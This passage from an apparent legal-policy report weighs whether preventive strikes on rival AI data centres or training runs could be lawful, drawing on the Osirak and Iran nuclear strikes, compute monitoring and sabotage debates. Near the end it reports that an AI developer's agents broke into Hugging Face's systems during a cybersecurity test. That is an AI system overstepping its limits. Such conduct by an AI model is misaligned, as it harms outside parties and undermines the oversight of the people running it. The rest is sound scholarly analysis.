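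Steven Zipperstein and Andrew Tucker defended the strikes on two grounds in the journal JUSTICE. The first is that Israel was responding to attacks that Iran and its proxies had been making since 13 April 2024. The second is anticipatory self-defence, which they assess using factors like Bethlehem's. They conclude that Israel was unlikely to get a later chance to remove the threat with less collateral damage, and that its critics had proposed no credible alternative, though critics would say that the alternative was to continue negotiating.

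Several of the field's best-known scholars disputed the legality of Israel's attack. Marko Milanovic called it "almost certainly illegal" on the known facts, according to Middle East Eye. Terry Gill, writing for the Lieber Institute, reached the same conclusion and considered whether the aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons might at least reduce Israel's responsibility. Michael Schmitt and Nicholas Tsagourias had invoked the last-window test in Israel's favour, according to Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025). The article rejects the test both as a statement of existing law and as a proposal for changing it.

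Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, took a position between these camps. They agreed in Just Security that international law gives no right to preventive self-defence. But in a version for the Israel Democracy Institute, they noted that Israel's first statements could be read as describing a new phase of a war already under way. On that view, Israel did not need to show that a new attack was imminent, because the fighting of 2024 had never ended. The argument is useful to a government with thin evidence of imminence, and it was made again in 2026.

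The United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June. It said in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel and aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Collective self-defence relies on the right of the state being defended, so the legality of the American strikes depends on Israel's claim, as Articles of War's *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* points out.

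Governments mostly avoided the question of whether the 2025 strikes on Iran were legal. In *Legal debate on the conflict between Israel and Iran* (2025), Alexander Orakhelashvili, a professor at the University of Birmingham, found few official legal arguments beyond Australia's position and Israel's own letter, which he called "rather sparse on legal detail". Cohen and Shany observed that France, Germany and the United States had reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Iran asked the UN to condemn both attackers and cited Resolution 487 against them, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). The Security Council could condemn Israel in that 1981 resolution because the United States voted for it, but in 2025 the United States was one of the attackers and had a veto.

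### The campaign that began in 2026

Iran's nuclear programme was probably further from a bomb in February 2026 than it had been the previous June. President Trump had claimed that the first American strikes "obliterated" the sites, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said shortly before the new war that Iran was not enriching uranium, though it was trying to regain the ability to do so. Negotiators had held a third round of indirect talks, mediated by Oman, and were preparing for more in Vienna when the bombing began. The attackers killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit missile forces and government targets across the country. Trump called for regime change.

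The American legal case, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), contains no estimate of when Iran might have a bomb. Michael Waltz, the US ambassador, presented the campaign as the latest stage of an "ongoing" armed conflict and as collective self-defence of Israel. He wrote that any judgment of imminence had to take account of Iran's conduct since 1979, and listed the hostage crisis, the bombing of the Marine barracks and attacks by groups that Iran supports. He also said that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures.

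A former drafter of such letters disputed these claims in Just Security. The existence of an armed conflict determines which rules govern the fighting, but not whether a state may start a new round of it. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, for example, but that did not make Russia's later attack lawful. The fighting with Iran had in any case stopped with a ceasefire in June 2025. Iran's past attacks also cannot give a state a right to use force that lasts 47 years. The article cites the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, who resigned on 17 March and wrote that Iran had posed "no imminent threat to our nation".

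The critics seem to have the stronger argument on imminence, because Waltz's letter offered a history of hostility instead of evidence of a coming attack. However, Duke University's article on the *Caroline* doctrine offers three independent justifications for the campaign, and an opinion piece, JNS's *War against Iran*, calls it a classic exercise of self-defence in a war that Iran had been waging for nearly 47 years. Like Waltz's letter, the opinion piece relies heavily on past violence.

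Other states disagreed about the attack at the Council's emergency meeting on the first day, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. China found it "shocking" that the attack came during negotiations, and Colombia warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defence. Bahrain, which Iran had struck in retaliation, held Iran fully responsible. Britain said it had played no part and wanted a negotiated solution. Khachatryan complains that Britain, France and Germany then called on Iran to negotiate without saying whether the attack was lawful, and that Australia's prime minister supported the attack. He fears that such responses endorse a theory with no limit, under which a state may bomb any country it thinks might one day develop a dangerous capability.

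In *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold*, Ranuli Senaratne and Chaga Bihari Mahingoda see a longer pattern of "imminence inflation", their term for recasting a speculative threat as an imminent one. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found none of the weapons that Washington had described. The example is an imperfect fit, because the formal American justification was that Iraq had breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution. But it shows what can go wrong when the evidence concerns a hidden programme and the state that holds the evidence also decides to attack.

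### Fuelling, burial and the moving deadline

Israel argued in 1981 that fuelling the reactor would make a strike too deadly for civilians. Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, made an equivalent argument about Iran in 2012. He warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which it would have moved enough of its enrichment underground, chiefly to Fordow inside a mountain, that Israel's bombs could no longer stop it. Iran could then build a weapon whenever it chose. If that is right, a defender's last opportunity to strike comes before enough enrichment is underground, perhaps years before anyone assembles a bomb.

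The events of 2025 weaken the argument but do not refute it. Israel did not strike in 2012, and thirteen years later the United States bombed Fordow with weapons that Israel does not have. When the last opportunity to act passes therefore depends on who is acting. A state that says its own chance is about to pass must also consider whether an ally will still be able to act, which makes it harder to prove that this is its last opportunity. Israel could reply that no state's survival should have to depend on an ally's decision.

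Waltz made a variant of this argument in his letter, writing that Iran had greatly expanded its production of missiles in order to overwhelm its neighbours' air defences and so "provide a shield" while it rebuilt its nuclear programme. In this case the site would remain within reach, but Iran could make attacking it too dangerous. This is the closest he comes in the American letter to saying that a window was closing.

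All three versions have the same weakness. Fuelling a reactor, digging a tunnel and building missiles can each be lawful, and a state may dig because it fears being bombed. If protection counts as a reason to attack early, threats of attack give the target a reason to protect itself, and doing so brings the supposed deadline closer. An AI developer that moved its chips into a hardened data centre could start the same cycle.

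The Iranian case also raises doubts about whether a "last" window is really the last. Israel described June 2025 as its last window, but eight months later Israel and the United States attacked again, partly over Iran's efforts to rebuild. Israel could argue that the first attack created the second opportunity. Even so, engineers who survive a strike can rebuild what it destroyed, so a government may face what it considers a last opportunity more than once.

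### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to fissile material. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors could in principle count them as Eklund's staff counted fuel elements, but they would learn less from the count. A bomb contains its uranium, so an agency that can account for all of a country's uranium can be confident that the country has no uranium bomb. Training a model does not consume the chips, and it produces weights that someone can copy to other machines as quickly as any large file. An inspector who found every chip in its place would not know whether a dangerous model existed, or how many copies there were.

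Nuclear material also has a threshold set by physics. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, whoever owns it, and analysts can work out how long a given plant would take to make that much. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to train an AI model that could do another country catastrophic harm. More computing power generally produces a more capable model, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. A government could estimate when a rival will finish training, but it could not calculate the equivalent of a nuclear breakout time without an agreed threshold.

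The order of the steps matters even more for imminence. In a nuclear programme, enrichment, the step that outsiders measure best, comes before the slower work of building a weapon, and that work gives them more time. In AI, the slow step is training, which comes first and takes a great deal of equipment. When it ends, the developer has a working system that it can run at once.

How much time remains after that depends on the harm. A government seeking military advantage would still have to turn the model's abilities into weapons or operations and decide to use them, so the nuclear comparison holds fairly well. A terrorist group would still need materials, equipment and some skill, though a good model might shorten that stage considerably. If the danger is that a system escapes human control, the comparison fails, because nobody has to build anything further or decide to attack. Waiting for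 the second stage would be most dangerous in this case, but the legal argument for force would also be weakest, since there may be no attacker.

Fuelling a reactor has no exact counterpart in AI development either. A data centre does not fill with radioactive material when a model starts running, although bombing it would do more harm once hospitals or power companies relied on it. The nearest equivalent is the moment when copies of the weights leave the building. Israel could still have destroyed Osirak after the reactor became radioactive, though doing so would have caused terrible harm in Baghdad. Bombing a data centre after the weights had spread would not remove the danger, because copies would remain elsewhere.

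Another difference is that Blum, Sa'ar and Waltz all relied on years of hostility, and the argument that a war was already under way depends on it entirely. A state that wanted to strike an AI project in a country it had never fought would have to base its case on the programme alone. That case would be weaker than the one the Council rejected in 1981, when Israel could at least point to decades of Iraqi hostility.

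The nuclear cases also show how slowly governments move from concern to action. Israel followed Iraq's programme for about seven years before the raid, and even the last, specific warning left it only weeks to act. According to Just Security, the United States came close to attacking Iran in early January 2026 but waited because Israel and the American regional command were not ready for Iran's retaliation. It attacked nearly two months later, even though its planners had studied Iran for decades and it had bombed the country the year before. A government that had not already planned strikes on a rival's data centres would probably need longer.

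## Acquiring chips, power and data centres

A developer that wants to train the largest models must buy hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and build data centres to run them. Other governments can observe much of this work without the developer's help, often for a year or more before a site reaches full size. But the concrete, cables and cooling fans they see look the same whatever the owner plans to use them for.

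### What an outsider can see

The chips leave a commercial trail before the data centre exists, because so few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost all advanced processors, to the three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need, and to ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. They report that analysts have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include about 1.1 million that the analysts attribute to China and a larger group whose owners are smaller firms or unknown. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and the same analysts had traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, partly because they looked only for large sites.

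Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation finds data centre sites. Epoch is a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, mostly from public sources. By December 2026 it estimated that its database covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. One search began when Epoch's staff read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through satellite images of the county, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

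Analysts can tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by a combination of three features: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof; rows of diesel generators beside it; and a nearby electrical substation. They can estimate a site's power from its cooling. At one Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW, or 1,500 MW) for a single building, which they realised was far too high.

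Outsiders can date a data centre's construction as well as measure it. Epoch AI dates the start to when land clearing becomes visible, and low-resolution satellite images arrive about every three days, weather permitting. Once a building has a roof, Epoch AI allows 150 days by default for workers to install and connect the equipment, which gives outsiders about five months' notice before the chips start running. It allows longer if the cooling or power is still missing.

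Heat can show whether a data centre is in use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run and need cooling constantly, and infrared sensors may detect this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests also watching electricity use, which is related to how much computing a site does. But satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre runs AI or something else, and Epoch's analysts often cannot find out who is using a site because AI companies keep many of their rental deals secret.

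### Size, speed and warning time

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts its power for computing equipment alone at about 1,037 MW, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. About one in five such estimates will be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. Microsoft plans to reach about 2,263 MW at Fairwater in 2028.

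*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers some 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and finds that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months, while their cost and power needs doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, the first Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW. If the trend continued, the leading system in 2030 would need 9 GW, more than any existing industrial facility uses.

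Growth at the largest sites has since been somewhat faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months, faster than power because newer chips do more work for the same power.

The sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power, though the shortest figure is the developer's own projection. A government that noticed the land clearing would therefore have at least a year before the site reached that size, far longer than the 30 days the neighbour needed in the invented case.

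There would be less time before part of the site began work. Epoch saw no working capacity at Colossus 2 in early September 2025, but by 19 October it estimated the site had the computing power of 280,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip analysts use as a standard unit. The observations are intermittent, so the real change may have been less abrupt. Outside forecasts also change. In November 2025 Epoch expected Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027, but a year later it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028.

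This stage gives more notice than any later one, but it gives notice of a building rather than an attack. Cleared land is not the specific sign that sets S in the timing device. Even a correct estimate of a site's size doesn't show what the site is used for. Epoch lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, and its analysts warn that a site can run many jobs at once. If the owner moved half the chips from answering customers' requests to training a new model, the roof might look the same.

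### Arnold's two mistakes

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on states being able to watch one another's progress, especially their compute, chips and data centres. Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), agrees that governments should track all three but doubts that doing so would show how close a rival is to a dangerous system. He describes two ways a government could go wrong.

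In his false-positive case, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China may retaliate. In his false-negative case, American spies fail to notice that Chinese developers are using a powerful new model architecture. China's chip count doesn't alarm the United States, so it does nothing, and China reaches superintelligence first.

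The false positive is the more likely mistake at this stage, because nearly every large data centre has an innocent commercial explanation. The law also treats it more harshly, since a government that bombed the cloud project would have attacked a country that was not about to attack anyone. Arnold notes that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only run consumer services, but he is not optimistic that either government would do so accurately and in time.

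Arnold's evidence for the false negative is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed the model with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models required, and credited better algorithms, among other things. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold concludes that governments should also follow new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning efficiently from data.

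The R1 episode shows that counting hardware can mislead. The correlation above 95 per cent that Hendrycks and colleagues cite describes a general pattern across many models, and a single developer can get much more from its chips than its rivals do. But R1 roughly matched a kind of model that an American company had already built. It therefore supports the idea that a rival can catch up with less hardware more strongly than the idea that the first dangerous system would come from a modest site.

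Improvements in algorithms are much harder to observe than buildings. A government would need spies or informants to learn about them, and Arnold warns that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to copy it. A state that feared sabotage would also have reason to spread false reports understating its progress. The extra indicators he recommends may therefore improve a government's estimate without giving it evidence it could show to others.

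### Drawing the line at hardware

Abecassis instead argues, in the MIRI paper on deterrence, that if outsiders cannot see the later steps, states should set their red lines at earlier steps that outsiders can see. A red line is a publicly stated limit that triggers a response when a rival crosses it. It works only if the rival cannot take the unwanted step without crossing it, the state that draws it can monitor it, and both sides understand where it lies.

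Abecassis tests this against a line Hendrycks has proposed, thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks expects such a project to take months and to be visible from outside. Abecassis replies that the project might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, and that a developer could approach the line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would make the threat in order to be allowed to monitor, but it cannot make a convincing threat about a line it cannot monitor.

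Abecassis therefore suggests placing the line at advanced chip fabrication, or at the concentration of compute in the data centres that the most capable models require. Foreign governments could see a rival cross either one. He acknowledges that such a line would forestall all advanced AI development, not only the dangerous projects, and delay some of its benefits.

The proposal is strongest on monitoring. It is weaker on his own requirement that nobody can take the unwanted step without crossing the line, because a developer that learned to train a dangerous model on fewer chips could stay below it. Lowering the line to allow for this would cover more ordinary businesses. In November 2026, a line at 1,000 MW of computing power would have covered one site in Epoch's ranking, while a line at 800 MW would have covered three, all in the United States and all serving companies with many customers.

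His argument is about what states can monitor, not what the law allows, and the legal objection to using force at this stage is severe. A state that attacked because a rival had built a large data centre would be responding to capacity alone, the standard example of preventive force. Its self-defence claim would fail on both readings of imminence, since no attack would be near and building a data centre does not commit a company to launching an attack.

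The Security Council condemned Israel for destroying the Osirak reactor, which had far fewer peaceful uses than a commercial data centre. Announcing a red line would not change the legal position, since a state cannot turn another's lawful construction project into an armed attack by declaring it one. A government could make a legal case for acting during construction only if it had evidence beyond the construction itself, such as an order to use the finished system against a named country. Satellite images would then help to estimate when the attack would come, but they could not prove the intention to attack.

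An early line suits measures short of force much better than it suits force. Export controls on chips already operate at this stage, and a government can refuse a sale without showing that an attack is imminent.

### Hidden, dispersed and hardened sites

A red line based on a visible concentration of chips gives a builder a reason to hide or scatter them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A builder would need about a hundred sites of that size to match New Carlisle's power. The sites would also have to work together, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies the growing success of training across many smaller clusters as a challenge for detection. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for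 hidden sites will be the first part of any enforcement system to fail.

Larger sites can also escape notice. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares hiding data centres underwater, underground and in ordinary industrial buildings. Underwater data centres could support a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect the marine construction, but a finished site would be much harder to find except through its maintenance. Underground sites are easier to maintain, and a builder could pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. An ordinary industrial building is the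 easiest option because chips can arrive in normal shipments and workers attract no attention, but outsiders may have a better chance of detecting it once it is finished.

A site of 100,000 H100s would have equalled the largest in the world in September 2024. By late 2026 it would have had less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest, Colossus 2. Hiding a site of this size would therefore matter most if a developer could do something dangerous with hardware two years behind the frontier, and DeepSeek's example suggests that governments should not rule that out.

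Once a builder has moved its chips to places outsiders cannot find, outsiders can no longer stop it by force, and the closing point (C) arrives before training begins. Suppose the hostile government in the invented case had moved its hardware to secret sites on day 60. The closing point would then fall on day 60 instead of day 150. Because day 60 is 70 days before the first specific sign, the neighbour could not have stopped the attack even if it had responded to that sign within an hour. On the last-opportunity reading, the neighbour might have had a right to strike just before day 60, but it would have had no evidence to justify doing so.

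Burying a data centre would protect it less than hiding it, because the site would still need power and cooling. An attacker who could not reach the chips might still destroy a substation or the cooling equipment outside, unless the builder had buried those too or had its own protected power supply. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney think that a determined military project might put its data centres underground or in other places that are hard to strike. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that data centres are often the size of small cities, difficult to hide, and extremely expensive to secure against physical attack.

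If a rival disperses or buries its chips, that is weak evidence that a government's last opportunity to act is passing, though the government might be tempted to treat it as proof. Developers have ordinary reasons to spread out or protect their chips. Pilz and colleagues expect electricity shortages to push companies towards training in several places at once, and a company may strengthen its buildings against terrorists or storms.

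A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that states which value their ability to disable each other's projects might agree to keep their compute concentrated and unprotected. Such an agreement would keep the window open later, but each government would have to leave its most expensive infrastructure exposed to a rival.

### How long destroyed capacity takes to return

How long a strike on hardware delays AI development depends on what it destroys. According to a report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, one type of attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The details are redacted, so outsiders cannot check the claim. An outage that long is plausible, though, because buyers of generators and transformers already face long waits, and the report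 predicts that China, which makes many of these parts, will delay deliveries if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence.

If an attack destroyed the whole site, the owner would have to replace the chips too. Epoch estimates that each gigawatt of computing power costs $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. Builders have gone from empty land to a working data centre in under two years, so a replacement might take about that long if the owner could get the chips. A country that depended on foreign chips might have to wait much longer. A developer with several sites could move its work to the others instead of waiting.

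Growth elsewhere would also make up the loss. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI capacity and is adding another 100 over the next year at a steady rate. If an attacker destroyed half the existing capacity but left the construction sites and chip supply alone, the country would be back to 100 units in six months. If the attacker destroyed nine-tenths, recovery would take about eleven months. The attacker could lengthen the delay by also hitting construction sites and chip factories, but that would mean a much larger war.

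The country in this example would still lose time, and a year might matter a great deal in a close race. But a state that claims to be using its last chance to prevent an attack would have to explain how a delay of some months prevents it. It could answer that the delay gives diplomacy another opportunity, but other governments would then ask why it had not tried diplomacy during the year or more it spent watching the site go up.

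### The strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike soon afterwards damaged a third in Bahrain. UNIDIR describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres, although Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that the drone in Bahrain may have been aimed at something else. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the data centres there were still not working normally on 11 March.

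The strikes are a poor precedent for attacking an AI project during construction, because Iran was already fighting when it launched them, so nobody had to decide whether the data centres made an armed attack imminent. A legal analysis in Just Security addresses only whether the buildings were lawful targets once the fighting had begun, not whether Iran had any right to use force against the two Gulf states. Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. An attacker in doubt must presume that the building is civilian.

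Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the data centres' role in supporting the enemy's military. The Just Security lawyers answered that an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes. They found no public information on whether any military had been using the three sites.

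## The start of a training run

A data centre may only ever answer customers' requests. To produce a dangerous new model there, a developer has to start using its chips for training, so a threat might seem to begin at that point. The start of training could be compared either to sending a fleet towards an enemy port, which many lawyers regard as the beginning of an attack, or to laying a ship's keel, which they regard as only the beginning of construction.

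### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and earlier models

Until 2024, pre-training used nearly all the computation in a training run. OpenAI increased pre-training computation by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and much of the company's progress in those years came from that increase, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The later steps, called post-training, typically used about a hundredth as much computation as pre-training.

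Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make reinforcement learning, now the main part of post-training, work well at a much larger scale. They used it to build "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. For example, a developer could match a model that had cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training by spending about $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

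A developer can also skip pre-training by starting from a model it already has. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. For 18 months the company improved its models through post-training alone.

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest run it names, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's AI company, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may have taken more. OpenAI called it the company's largest run and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs, the usual AI chips, at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

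Runs have also become longer. Using estimates for 38 large language models, Epoch AI calculates that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. Extrapolating the trend gives runs of roughly seven months in late 2026 and nine months in about May 2027, though Epoch's range for reaching the nine-month limit is August 2025 to September 2029.

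### One start among many

The first day of pre-training may look much like any other day inside a big developer. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6 per cent of its spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

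A large developer can do many training runs at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025. One million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of GPT-4. Even the developer may not know at the start what a run will become. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably intended the model it released as GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5.

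The start is even harder to define when a model is trained from an earlier one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the successor, on 17 November. A seven-month run would not fit into those eleven weeks, so OpenAI probably either overlapped the work on the two models or built on a model it already had. The start of work on GPT-6.2 could be dated to the first experiments, the pre-training of its base model or the latest round of reinforcement learning, and these dates might be many months apart.

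### What a foreign state could detect

To notice the start of a run, an outsider would have to see a change in what a site's chips are doing. Pre-training keeps a large block of chips busy on one job day and night, while customers' requests tend to rise and fall with the working day. A government that could measure a site's electricity use closely might notice the difference, unless the developer filled the quiet hours with other work.

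Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers. The model makes many attempts at each task before the algorithm adjusts its weights, and each attempt uses the same kind of computation as answering a customer. Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning "inference-heavy" for this reason, where inference means running an existing model. They were estimating costs and did not test whether an outsider could tell reinforcement learning from serving customers, but the overlap suggests that power use and heat would reveal little about which was happening.

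Final training runs are also hard to detect because they may use only a small share of a company's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users. If final runs took a tenth of research computing, as they did in 2024, they used about a twentieth of the total. A very large run like Astra's is a better target for surveillance because it uses so many chips in one place, although OpenAI disclosed the number only when it released the model.

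A government might learn more from spies. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), expects American companies' security to be too weak to stop China from following technical developments inside their projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also think states can probably see a good deal at present, because frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn this could change. A state that relied on secret sources to make its legal case for force would struggle to publish its evidence, which the Chatham House Principles ask states to do where they reasonably can.

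### Run size as a guide to danger

Even if a government learned that a rival had begun a training run, and how large it was, it would still need to estimate what the finished model could do. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. That is true across many models, but the proxy can be badly wrong for the one model that a state deciding whether to use force has to judge.

Ranking models by the size of their final training runs can put them in the wrong order, and GPT-5 is the best-known example. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, yet Epoch concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had very likely used less computation to train it. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model, because doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could spare while rivals were releasing better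 coding models.

Training compute is still a rough guide to where the frontier will be in a few years, which may be good enough for regulators deciding which developers must report their runs. Epoch counted only GPT-5's final run, and OpenAI's total spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computation overall. Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would return to the older trend, and OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run supports that prediction.

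It is sometimes unclear which computation counts toward a model's training total. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, Epoch AI sees no obvious answer to whether the small model's total should include the computation that went into the large one. Further training of an existing model raises a similar problem, because the new run may be small while the resulting model keeps the abilities from earlier runs. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does not count such variants separately. An outsider who watched only for large new runs could miss a variant that had gained a dangerous ability.

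Better algorithms also reduce the computation that any given ability requires. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. If a government decided today that any run above 100 units of computation was dangerous, a developer could produce the same model two years later with about 11 units at the central rate, 25 at the slowest, or about 3 at the fastest. The government would have to keep lowering its limit, and the uncertainty about where to put it would grow each year.

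### Growth in small steps

A developer could also avoid provoking a response by scaling up gradually. Delaney describes how the United States might slowly increase its installed computing capacity and the size of its training runs, so that China never sees a clear break that warrants a response. He thinks even the transition to AI systems speeding up AI research is gradual and has no clear starting point.

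The industry's normal growth would hide such steps without anyone intending it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so each quarter's total is about 25% higher than the last. Epoch also thinks developers can probably add new chips to a run that is already under way. A run could therefore start at an ordinary size and end as the largest in the world.

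A published limit would not solve the problem. If a state announced that it would respond to any run above 100 units, its rival could train one model with 95 units and the next with 99. If the rival then used 101, the state would have to explain why 2 more units justified an attack.

Delaney answers his own point in two ways. First, an ambiguous line can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a member shot it down, but he thinks Russia would be bolder if it knew that nobody would respond. Second, a state can show where its line lies by starting with small acts of interference and increasing them gradually, which leaves time to negotiate.

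The comparison with Russian aircraft is limited, because an aircraft that crosses a border has already entered another state's territory, while a developer training a model at home has not. A state can deter a rival just by making it afraid of what the state might do. But to justify force, the state has to give other governments a reasonable and objective basis for believing that an attack is coming, and a deliberately vague line does not help it do that.

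### Whether interruption prevents harm or delays it

Abecassis, in the MIRI paper on deterrence, argues that sabotage would mostly delay a rival's project. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during pre-training, so they would probably notice interference well before the run ended. They could then start again or return to the last good copy of the model. He expects physical attacks to reach only part of a rival's hardware, slowing the project without ending it. In two tabletop exercises he describes, the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. He had yet to see a game in which this halted AI development, though he admits that the sample is small.

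Suppose a developer plans a 210-day run and saves its progress every day. If an attack disables the computers for 60 days, the run finishes around day 270, whether the attack comes on day 30 or day 150. The delay depends on how long repairs take, so an attacker gains nothing in particular by striking at the start.

A developer that lost every copy of a model would still know how to train it. Denain and Wu argue that most research computing goes into finding out what works, so a competitor that learns the answer could reproduce a frontier model for a fraction of the original cost. The original developer would be in an even better position to do so.

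OpenAI stopped and resumed some of its training in the summer of 2026. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and released GPT-6 Astra six days later. But OpenAI chose when to stop and its equipment stayed intact, so the episode is weak evidence of how fast a developer would recover from an attack.

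Those who take sabotage more seriously reply that delay can be enough. Delaney would count a six-month delay as a success, because he thinks the danger to China lies in the size of the American lead, and China could use the time to catch up. He adds that computing is still very centralised, that protecting it would take the developer more time and money, and that a government that suspected tampering might not trust its own model with military work. Abecassis doubts that delay would deter a state that expected to win lasting dominance. He thinks an opponent would have to threaten much broader punishment, with a higher risk of war.

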